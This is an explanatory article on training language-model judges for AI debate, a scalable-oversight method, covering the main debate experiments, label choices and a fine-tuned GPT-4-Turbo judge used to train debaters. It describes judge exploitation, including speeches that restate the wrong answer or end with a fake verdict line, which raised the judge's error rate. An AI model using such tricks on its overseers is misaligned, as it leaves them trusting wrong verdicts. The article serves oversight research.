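# Training language model judges on debate transcripts and verdicts

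## What does it mean to train the judge of a debate?

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two copies of a system argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. The method belongs to scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to check AI outputs whose flaws the checker could not find alone. An experimenter can use the judge without further training, for instance by giving a language model a prompt that explains the task, or can first train it on past debates, each paired with the correct answer or with the decision of a human who read the debate.

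### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then reads everything and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The paper's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either fact. The debate follows one line of dispute and, after four short statements, reaches a point simple enough to settle. A full comparison of the two places would have taken pages.

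The method rests on an empirical claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, debaters that practise against copies of themselves (self-play) should drift towards honest arguments, because a dishonest one loses to a competent reply. They also proved that, with optimal debaters and a judge limited to polynomial-time computations, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge checking one unopposed answer reaches only the smaller class NP. They call this an analogy, and the idealised judge carries out its own small step without error, whereas real judges make mistakes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked the same year whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion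 and deception.

The judge's reliability matters because its verdict is used in two ways. It gives the overseer an answer to a question they cannot check directly, and it is the reward that trains the debaters through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score highly. A judge that favours the longer speech therefore gives some wrong answers and also trains the debaters to be long-winded. The second use may well matter more, since Irving and colleagues note that a finished system need not hold debates at all and can just give its opening answer.

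Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every debate needed to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates. They thought the judge model could be weaker than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Their paper also contains the first trained judge, although it judged images, specifically handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, or four in a harder version. It was trained on pixels picked at random from the nonzero ones, and learned to name the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The researchers then kept the judge fixed. Two players who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely,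 and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. A search algorithm chose the players' moves by trying 10,000 continuations per turn against the judge, so the players themselves were not trained. The honest player won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

Those figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits on random pixels but compared only the two that the players had claimed in the game (although the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked). In a stricter version, the judge chose among all ten digits and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The honest player's share of wins then fell to 74.4% and 59.7%, both still higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

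The judge learned from random pixels, but in the game it saw pixels that players had picked to win, and its errors changed as a result. On random pixels it confused many pairs of digits, while in the game the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, so that a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players may show only nonzero pixels, which kept the honest player from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. This is a small early case of judge exploitation, in which a debater wins through the judge's systematic errors rather than through better arguments. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge fixed, arguing that joint training, where the judge and debaters learn in the same run, assumes knowledge of the truth that debate is supposed to work without.

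### Debating a story that the judge cannot read

Experiments in ordinary language need debaters who know more than the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created that gap by withholding a text from the judge. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and kept only hard questions, which most readers get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers get right. The stories were public-domain science fiction averaging about 27,700 characters, so judges were unlikely to know the plots beforehand.

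For each session, the researchers kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had found most tempting, and randomly assigned one to each debater. The debaters read the story. The judge saw the question and the two options and stated a starting probability for each. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software had checked against the story and highlighted. After each round the judge could ask questions, reported an updated probability, and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to hear another round.

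The quotations matter because without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different plot and the judge would have no way of noticing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same hidden-passage design with language models as debaters, and checked the quotations automatically. The tool ignores punctuation and capitalization, looks for an exact match in the story, and tags each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge's instructions are to trust only the verified ones. Model judges were less accurate when they saw the arguments without quotations. Debaters need to reveal very little of the story, however. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the quotations revealed 3.5% of it on average.

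Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. One expert, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. The answer is wrong exactly half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. The consultant gets double the character limits, which keeps the amount of text per round equal to that of a debate. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, that training rewards whatever sounds true. The gap between debate and consultancy estimates what an informed opponent adds.

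A second control is the blind judge, who sees the question and options but no transcript. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, blind human judges were right 60% of the time, somewhat above chance, and blind models were right 48% of the time. The choice of options gives people a slight hint, and any debate score should be compared with the blind judges' accuracy.

### Two collections of judged debates

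Later work on training judges uses the labeled transcripts from both studies. Each transcript has a gold label, the answer that QuALITY marks as correct, and most also have a human verdict with a stated confidence.

The 2023 collection came from 19 people at New York University who took turns as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student trained in Jewish legal reasoning. They completed 413 sessions between February and August. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but the judge was always human.

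For the later collection, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 annotators through a commercial platform and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Selecting for correct answers would have let the gold labels influence the choice of judges. All the arguments were written by models, and the annotators made 6,476 judgements, 953 of them in the final test on 47 questions.

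| Collection | Who argued | Format | Human judgements | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | debate | 154 | 84% |
| | people | consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| | GPT-4 | debate | 87 | 78% |
| | GPT-4 | consultancy | 76 | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, final test | GPT-4-Turbo | debate | 953 with consultancy | 88% |
| | GPT-4-Turbo | consultancy | (included above) | 78% |
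| | nobody | blind judge | 480 | 60% |

Accuracy here is the share of sessions in which the judge favours the correct answer. It depends on the debaters as well as the judge. When Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters, the same kind of human judges were less accurate, and the most common cause of error in the study's debates was that the correct side chose poor quotations. Studies of model debaters therefore usually measure accuracy on self-play debates, where neither side can win by being the stronger model.

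Both kinds of label contain errors. Human verdicts on debates disagree with the gold label in 12% to 22% of cases, depending on who argued. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards how correct the gold label was, the debaters called it arguable in 10% of cases and wrong in 3%. From these answers, the researchers estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% on any judge's accuracy. The size of the 2023 collection is also unclear. Khan and colleagues took 569 training samples from its human debates, but the published analysis covers only 154 debates, so either the released data hold more debates or one debate supplied several samples.

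When a judge states its confidence, we can measure its calibration, or how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bands of confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 70% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and 40 verdicts at 95% and gets 85% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Michael and colleagues report an error of 0.11 for final verdicts in the human debates, against 0.16 or 0.17 in their other three conditions. Their judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, where verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. The judges in the 2024 debates were underconfident.

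Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling for the model debaters in that collection. In the final test, the debater wrote 16 versions of each speech. A second model, which like the judge had not read the story, read each version alongside a dummy reply from the opponent and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. The version with the highest probability went into the transcript. This changed no model's parameters, but it already pushed speeches towards whatever a judge finds convincing.

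To compare the persuasive skill of many debaters, they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The researchers ran a tournament in which each pair of debaters argued both sides of every question, then chose the ratings that best fit the observed win rates. Averaged over their model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an Elo rating of 141 against zero for a plain Claude 2.1, which implies that it would win about 69% of debates between the two. An Elo rating needs no gold labels, because it is based only on which debater the judge preferred. The rating therefore depends on the judge, and debaters that exploit a judge's bad habits will get high ratings.

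### From transcript to verdict

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further to reproduce given outputs for given inputs. For a judge, the input is a prompt with the question, the two options and the transcript, and the output is a single letter, "A" or "B". Khan and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo in this way, first cut the human judge's closing remarks from each transcript, because judges often wrote there which side they were leaning towards.

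A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Say that after reading a transcript the model gives 0.7 to "A" and 0.3 to "B". Training compares these numbers with the label through the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the probability on "A" and y is 1 if the label is "A" and 0 if it is "B". If the label is "A", the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. If it is "B", the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.204. A judge that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 whatever the label. The training algorithm shifts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of transcripts, and repeats this over the data. If p for this transcript rises to 0.8 and the label is "A", the loss drops to 0.223.

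The loss depends on calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose the model cannot tell a hundred transcripts apart, and 80 of them have the label "A". Giving "A" a probability of 0.8 every time produces an average loss of 0.500. A probability of 0.7 produces 0.526, and 0.95 produces 0.640, because the 20 confident mistakes each have a loss of about 3.0. The average loss is lowest when the probability matches the true frequency. Michael and colleagues gave their human judges the same incentive by scoring them on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round.

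The label can also be a probability. If a human judge ended a debate 80% sure of "A", y is 0.8, and by the same formula a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.526. Michael and colleagues proposed that a future model judge might learn from gold answers, human credences, or both.

The trained judge gives its confidence along with its verdict. One can ask the model to write a percentage, but it is more common to take the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers and rescale them to sum to one. If "A" has 0.60, "B" has 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, the judge's confidence in A is 0.75. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements from both collections and read its confidence from the probabilities attached to the two debaters' names. They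 then used that confidence as the debaters' reward. A speech that moves the judge from 0.55 to 0.70 gets a higher reward even though the verdict stays the same, so debaters get a finer signal than wins and losses, provided that the judge's probabilities are informative.

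## Should the judge learn the correct answer, the human verdict or the human's reasoning?

A training transcript can be labelled with the correct answer (a gold label), a human verdict or a human judge's written reasoning. In each case, training moves the judge's probabilities towards how often each label occurs among transcripts that look alike to the judge, so the choice of label determines what the judge's confidence means. A confidence of 0.8 in A is an estimate that A is correct in 80% of such debates if the judge was trained on gold labels, or that a human judge would pick A 80% of the time if it was trained on human verdicts. A judge trained on written reasoning learns to write the reasoning a human judge would have written, including the verdict at the end.

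### What each label rewards

Training on gold labels rewards a judge for reaching the right answer by any route, including routes that bypass the debate. Michael and colleagues point out that the QuALITY stories are public-domain texts, so a language model may well have seen them in its original training. A judge that remembers the plot can match the gold label without weighing the arguments, and its verdicts then give the debaters no reason to argue well. Human verdicts make this shortcut less effective because the human had only the debate to go on. When the honest debater argues badly and the human picks the wrong answer, a judge that answers from memory fails to match the label. Michael and colleagues thought human verdicts might help for this reason but doubted they would fully solve the problem. The problem did not appear in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where blind model judges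 did no better than guessing.

Human verdicts are the natural label for questions of taste, because the judge's task is then to predict what people prefer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on human preferences. It predicted people's choices on new items better than a majority vote of eight untrained model judges, scoring 50.5 against 47.9 overall on one measure and 55.8 against 50.4 on another. The vote fell short partly because the untrained judges tended to agree with one another, including when they were wrong.

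When a debate has a correct answer, agreement with humans is only a means to accuracy. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that a gap between human and model judges can come from bias in either the humans or the model. When it comes from the humans, training the model to close the gap makes the model worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) claims that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies. That seems right about biases but too strong about inconsistencies, which training can average out under conditions set out below.

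### Gold labels against imitated reasoning

In an appendix on improving model judges, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the 569 human-debate samples in two ways. One version learned to output only the letter of the correct answer (the gold label), and the other learned to imitate the human's reasoning about the answer.

Khan and colleagues cut the judges' closing remarks because a judge who leans towards one side there leaks the answer. The judges were right in 84% of the human debates, so a model could have reached roughly that accuracy on the training data by copying the judge's leaning, while learning little about arguments. This shortcut would then have failed on debates without messages from a human judge. The leak would be worse with human verdicts as labels, because the closing remarks nearly give away the verdict.

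The judge's earlier messages can also leak information, though less directly, because a judge who keeps asking one side for evidence is showing doubt about that side. In Michael and colleagues' protocol, the debaters also see the judge's probabilities after each round, so a debater's reply could reveal them. When training a judge on interactive debates, it would be better to strip every judge message, as Khan and colleagues did for the few-shot examples described below.

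The gold-label judge improved until it was about as accurate as an untrained Claude 2.1. The judge that imitated human reasoning became less accurate. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to deliberation being difficult for language models, and say that learning to imitate human reasoning keeps the model from learning to deliberate efficiently.

Suppose a human's reasoning runs to 99 tokens and the verdict is one more. The training loss covers all 100 tokens, so training mostly pushes the model to match the human's wording. When the trained model judges a new debate, it writes its own reasoning first and then picks the letter that fits. If the reasoning sounds like a human judge but misreads a quotation, the verdict will probably reflect the misreading. The human judges' writing is also a poor source of reasoning to learn from. They wrote to question the debaters and demand evidence during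 the debate, and they didn't write down much of the thinking that led to their verdicts.

Reasoning before a verdict can help a judge. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason step by step, judge the same debate several times and take the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points, and three votes were enough. So the problem may be a weak model copying human prose. The more recent *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses reasoning from a stronger model judge instead. Its judge first learns to reproduce the stronger judge's reasoning and scores, and then a second stage of training rewards it for getting close to the reference score. It trains on about 164,000 examples, nearly 300 times as many as Khan and colleagues had.

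The appendix is weak evidence for a general rule about labels. It covers one model, now several generations old, and one small data set. It also leaves out the most useful comparison, a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts alone. Unlike the gold-label judge, the judge trained on human reasoning has to write prose and learns from reasoning that sometimes leads to the wrong answer. Either difference could explain the drop in accuracy.

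Fine-tuning can also make a judge more accurate without making it better at weighing arguments. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on 3,349 human labels, where the training mainly taught the model to answer in the expected format. A simple classifier trained on the same labels, using the unmodified judge's internal activations, did better. Those labels were preferences between answers, not verdicts on debates, but something similar could explain part of Khan and colleagues' result. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias of all their judges, meaning that its verdict often changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and fine-tuning could have raised its accuracy by reducing that bias.

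### A few examples in the prompt

Khan and colleagues also tried teaching the judge without changing its parameters. They used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the case to decide. They randomly chose transcripts of human debates with three rounds and fewer than 1,600 tokens, removed all the judge's messages, and added the letter of the correct answer after each transcript. They balanced the order of the answers across the examples.

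With two to four examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as examples were added, and the other judges' accuracy levelled off or fell beyond about four. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker model, could thus learn from 569 examples through fine-tuning but not from four in its prompt. A plausible explanation is that examples in a prompt help a model use an ability it already has, whereas fine-tuning can change the ability.

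The researchers expected debates that human judges got wrong to make better examples. In these debates the gold label corrects the human verdict, which might show the model what kinds of arguments mislead people. With up to four examples, these debates worked no better than random ones, and with more than four, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell. If the examples had been teaching the model to weigh difficult arguments, the choice of debates would probably have mattered more, though four examples are too few to settle this.

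Balancing the labels in a judge's few-shot examples is a sensible precaution. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of "yes" and "no" examples given to a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions, while keeping the answers fixed. Too many "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without bringing the judge closer to human consensus. Too many "no" examples had no comparable effect. The experiment did not cover judges that choose between two sides, as a debate judge does, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over. It is still a reason to repeat any few-shot comparison with several draws of examples, since a 6-point gain is smaller than the shifts that the mix of labels alone produced in that experiment.

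### When a judge can beat the people who labelled its data

Whether a judge trained on human verdicts repeats every human mistake depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose humans judge 100 debates and get 10 wrong.

Suppose first that the human judges' errors are random, as when a tired judge clicks the wrong button or skims a speech that another would have read properly. Debates that look alike then carry the right verdict nine times in ten, and the model minimizes its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9. If it always picks the likelier answer, it gets every debate right.

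Now suppose the 10 wrong human verdicts fall among 12 debates that share a misleading pattern, such as a wrong answer backed by a vivid quotation taken out of context. The model learns to give the wrong answer in these debates a probability of 10/12, or 0.83, and picks it in all 12. It is then right in 88 debates, compared with 90 for the humans.

Let e be the share of wrong human verdicts among debates that the model treats as alike. Training on these verdicts pushes the model's probability on the correct answer towards 1 − e. If e is below one half, the model corrects every human error in the group. If e is above one half, it also gets wrong the debates that humans judged correctly.

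| Where the 10 human errors fall (invented) | Share of the group humans get wrong | Judge's probability on the correct answer | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100 debates | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Among 25 debates with a shared pattern | 40% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Among 12 debates with a shared pattern | 83% | 0.17 | 12 |

The example assumes that the model has enough data to learn the frequencies. A large model trained for too long on a few hundred transcripts can instead memorise individual labels, including the mistaken ones. The judge in the first row is also miscalibrated. It is right every time but states 90% confidence, because it is predicting what humans say. If the debaters' reward is the judge's confidence, the reward is distorted in the same way.

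Gold labels would fix the third row if something in the 12 transcripts reveals the correct answer. The judge would then learn that the vivid quotation is a warning sign. Gold labels also contain errors, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei, draws the same distinction in a 2025 Alignment Forum post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He models the human judge as a source of random answers to each question. An oversight method can overcome random errors by sampling enough answers, but more samples do not correct systematic ones.

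### Which kind of error do human judges make?

Arnesen and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of the human verdicts in their judge's training data might be wrong. Khan and colleagues' data give some idea of how random such errors are. The researchers had between four and eight judgements for each question in each format, so they added up the confidence that different judges had placed in each answer and took the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy on debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which means that other judges would have outvoted most of the wrong verdicts.

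That is encouraging for verdict labels, but it probably overstates what a trained judge could recover. Khan and colleagues did not determine whether pooling cancelled out the judges' own mistakes or the honest debater's poor performances. A trained judge reads one transcript at a time, so it could learn to avoid the mistakes, but it cannot supply a quotation that the honest debater failed to use. The researchers sorted the wrong verdicts by cause, allowing several causes for each. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the misjudged debates, and the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26%. The judge had been inattentive in 25% and had clicked the wrong answer by accident in 4%. Better labels could help with inattention and accidents, but even a judge trained on perfect gold labels has little to work with when the evidence is missing from the transcript.

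On subjects where people start with false beliefs, errors look much less random. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates, with no hidden text, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. People with the same false belief will tend to make the remaining errors on the same questions. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%, far below the 95% or more that pooling achieved in Khan and colleagues' study, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

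The model judges in that experiment were much more accurate than the people. Without any instruction to adopt a belief, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before it read a debate and 90.4% afterwards, so fine-tuning it on those human verdicts would teach it to make mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage debates, people were more accurate, at 88% compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judge. Human verdicts are therefore worth imitating only on questions that people judge better than the model already does, and such questions probably become rarer as models improve.

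Training the debaters may also change the mix of errors in the verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It is about AI agents doing safety research, but training debaters against human-like judges creates similar pressure. Verdicts on untrained debaters might then contain mostly scattered errors, while verdicts on highly trained ones contain more errors with a common cause.

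### What each label costs

Human verdicts take a long time to collect. Khan and colleagues' annotators spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of more than nine minutes each. People also remember what they have read, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story, and Khan and colleagues ended up with 200 questions they could use with human judges. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from first pilots to final results.

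Some methods make verdicts more accurate without using any correct answers, but they take more judging time. Pooling six judgements takes about an hour of work per label at the rate above. Dropping uncertain verdicts takes less time. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence in debates without judge interaction, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. But this removes many close debates from the training set, and a judge has the most to learn from those.

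Creating a gold label takes a lot of human work, but the label can be reused. For QuALITY, someone had to read a whole story and write the question, and three to five others then answered it with unlimited time. The same label applies to every debate that models hold about that question, so a researcher can generate a thousand new transcripts with known answers without any more human reading.

Human judges need extra time to write out their reasoning, and Khan and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to collect it as a training target. It can still be useful to researchers. In that study, they read the judges' explanations to work out why 161 verdicts were wrong.

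People want debate for questions whose answers nobody knows. Those questions have no gold labels, but humans can still give verdicts on them. To train AI debaters, Michael and colleagues therefore plan to build the judge from human judgements of debates on many subjects, then keep adding human judgements as the debaters improve and move on to new subjects.

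## What changed when a judge was fine-tuned on human verdicts?

Arnesen and colleagues have published the most detailed account of a debate judge fine-tuned on human verdicts. They mainly wanted to train debaters, and needed a judge whose confidence could serve as the reward. They kept the hidden-passage setup and the QuALITY questions.

### Why GPT-4-Turbo needed further training

The researchers first tried existing models as judges. Smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 made too many mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate but badly overconfident. The probabilities it gave to the two debaters' names clustered near 0 and 1, and when the researchers asked it to write a percentage instead, the number was only loosely related to how often it was right. Debaters can learn little from such a judge, because weak and strong speeches earn almost the same reward.

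GPT-4-Turbo also tended to side with a lone consultant, who defended the wrong answer in half the cases. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), one of the three researchers, recalled that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy could be at most about 60%, which it would reach by accepting every correct consultant and 80% of the incorrect ones. With such a judge, consultancy does badly largely because the judge tends to agree with the consultant, rather than because there is no opponent, so the comparison overstates the benefit of debate.

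The judge was also easy to manipulate. In preliminary tests, the researchers began and ended speeches for the wrong answer with a sentence that only restated the question and that answer. In another test, they ended the speech with a line in the format of the judge's own verdict, naming the speaker as the winner. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points.

### 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts

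The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo through OpenAI's training service on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two collections described earlier. They trained a single judge on both formats, which made the later comparison between debate and consultancy fairer.

Each label gave the name of the debater the human judge thought more likely to be right, followed by the judge's confidence from 50% to 100%. About 10% of these verdicts were probably wrong. The researchers had also tried training on gold labels, but this produced a less calibrated judge model, probably because gold labels don't include confidence.

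Arnesen and colleagues used only the first speech of each model-written consultancy, so that they could cover more questions without letting GPT-4-Turbo's speeches dominate the data. Khan and colleagues' annotators had given no verdict at that point, so Arnesen and colleagues used the verdict from after the third speech as the label. The judge therefore learned to predict the decision of someone who had read more than it had. Arnesen and colleagues defended this by saying that later verdicts are more accurate, and that Khan and colleagues had found judges no more accurate after three rounds than after one. They accepted that it might hurt calibration, but their final judge was close to perfectly calibrated.

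### Accuracy and calibration after fine-tuning

In the preliminary experiments, where each debater gave one speech, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. The test debates came from 16 debaters of varying strength, built from the open-weight models Llama-2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

Calibration improved more. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better, and a judge that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.29, worse than that baseline, even though its verdicts were right more often than not. After fine-tuning it scored 0.17. Confident mistakes raise the score most, because giving a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 produces a squared difference of 0.90, compared with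 0.36 for a probability of 0.6.

The two manipulations stopped working too. The 10-point gap fell to zero, and the judge no longer favoured the consultant. This is encouraging, but the researchers had designed both against the untrained judge. Someone looking for weaknesses in the fine-tuned judge might have found new ones.

The researchers had expected to read the judge's confidence from the percentage it wrote, since the training labels contained one. The probabilities on the debaters' names turned out to be much better, giving a nearly perfect calibration curve. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that the uncertainty in the percentages had somehow spread to the names during training. A simpler possible explanation is that the loss on the name pushes the model's probability towards how often human judges picked that debater in similar transcripts, while the loss on the percentage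 teaches the model to copy people's stated confidence, which contains errors of its own. Both explanations fit the result, and nobody has tested them against each other, for example by fine-tuning the same judge on names alone.

### From a judge's confidence to a trained debater

The debater was Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model than the judge. Before any fine-tuning, it greeted the "esteemed judge" and argued at length without a single quotation. To produce the starting model, the researchers trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches from the same two collections, mixed with 1,716 general instruction-following examples to preserve its other skills. The speeches included some by GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32, the strongest debater Khan and colleagues had built.

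Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored examples, whereas reinforcement learning usually updates a model while it plays. Each example pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

They built the pairs with a procedure they call branching rollouts. Each debate has two rounds, and in each round both sides write a speech without seeing the other's. One side is the target. On each of its turns, the model writes two versions of the speech, and the debate continues separately from each. The opponent writes one speech per branch. After two rounds there are four complete transcripts, and the judge gives each a confidence that the target is defending the correct answer. Each of the target's speeches is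 scored by the average confidence across the transcripts it appears in, which is two for a first-round speech and one for a second-round speech.

Suppose the judge's confidences are 0.85 and 0.75 in the branch that began with the first version of the opening speech, and 0.80 and 0.40 in the branch that began with the second. The first version then scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.6.

Ordinary DPO would record only that the first opening speech beat the second. The researchers replaced this with a graded target, the probability with which the model should prefer speech 0 over speech 1:

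P(0 over 1) = σ(γC₀ − γC₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C₀ and C₁ are the two scores, and γ controls how strongly a difference in confidence affects the preference. For debate, γ was 7. The two opening speeches, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, give σ(7 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.6) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Each debate yields three such pairs.

| Pair (invented confidences) | Scores | Graded target | Ordinary DPO target |
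|---|---|---|---|
| Opening speeches | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Second speeches, first branch | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Second speeches, second branch | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.94 | 1 |

The model's own preference is

P_θ(0 over 1) = σ(β[ln(π_θ(0)/π_ref(0)) − ln(π_θ(1)/π_ref(1))]),

where π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a speech, π_ref the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β was 0.5. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the preference is 0.5. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the target and this preference. For the opening speeches it starts at 0.693 and reaches its minimum, about 0.50, when the preference equals 0.80. That happens when the bracket equals 2.8, or in other words when training has multiplied the odds of the first speech against the second by e^2.8, about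 16. With a target of 1 there is no such stopping point, and the loss keeps falling as the odds grow. A small second term, with a weight of 0.005, rewards the model for making the better speech likely in absolute terms. Without it, the loss could fall while both speeches became less likely.

This scheme needs a calibrated judge. If an overconfident judge scores two speeches at 0.99 and 0.98, the target is σ(0.07), or 0.52, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. The researchers also tested rewards based on the logarithm of the confidence and on the log-odds. After one round of training, all three graded versions beat both the starting model and ordinary DPO by a clear margin, and the plain confidence did best overall.

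The 7,512 pairs came from 1,252 questions, each debated twice with the target switching sides, so the model learned to argue for wrong answers as often as for right ones. The researchers then generated the same number of pairs from debates by the improved model, pooled the two sets and trained again from the starting model. They trained consultants in the same way with γ = 10. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and its reward did not depend on the gold label, so debaters got the same reward for persuading it of a wrong answer as of a right one.

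### Stronger debaters, more accurate verdicts

The researchers tested saved versions of the debater from different points in training on 433 questions about stories that had not appeared in the training transcripts. Training made the debater better at winning. Based on Elo ratings, the starting model would be expected to win 31% of debates against the other versions, and the fully trained model 67%. In direct debates between the two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

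The judge was also more accurate when it read debates between stronger debaters. In self-play, its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the starting model, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge's parameters never changed and it had never seen a transcript from these debaters, so the improvement must come from the speeches. Consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge was no more accurate with the final consultant than with the first.

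To find out why debate did better, the researchers compared it with three forms of consultancy. Single consultancy is the standard version. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. Suppose the consultant for the correct answer, A, raises the judge's confidence in A to 0.7, while the consultant for B raises its confidence in B to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A. Under single consultancy, the judge gets one verdict right and one wrong. The ensemble is right because the average confidence in A is 0.55. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, though each consultant trained and wrote without an opponent.

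| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

These are the judge's accuracies averaged over all the saved versions. Easier questions are those where the starting debater chose the correct answer when allowed to choose a side. It did so 66% of the time.

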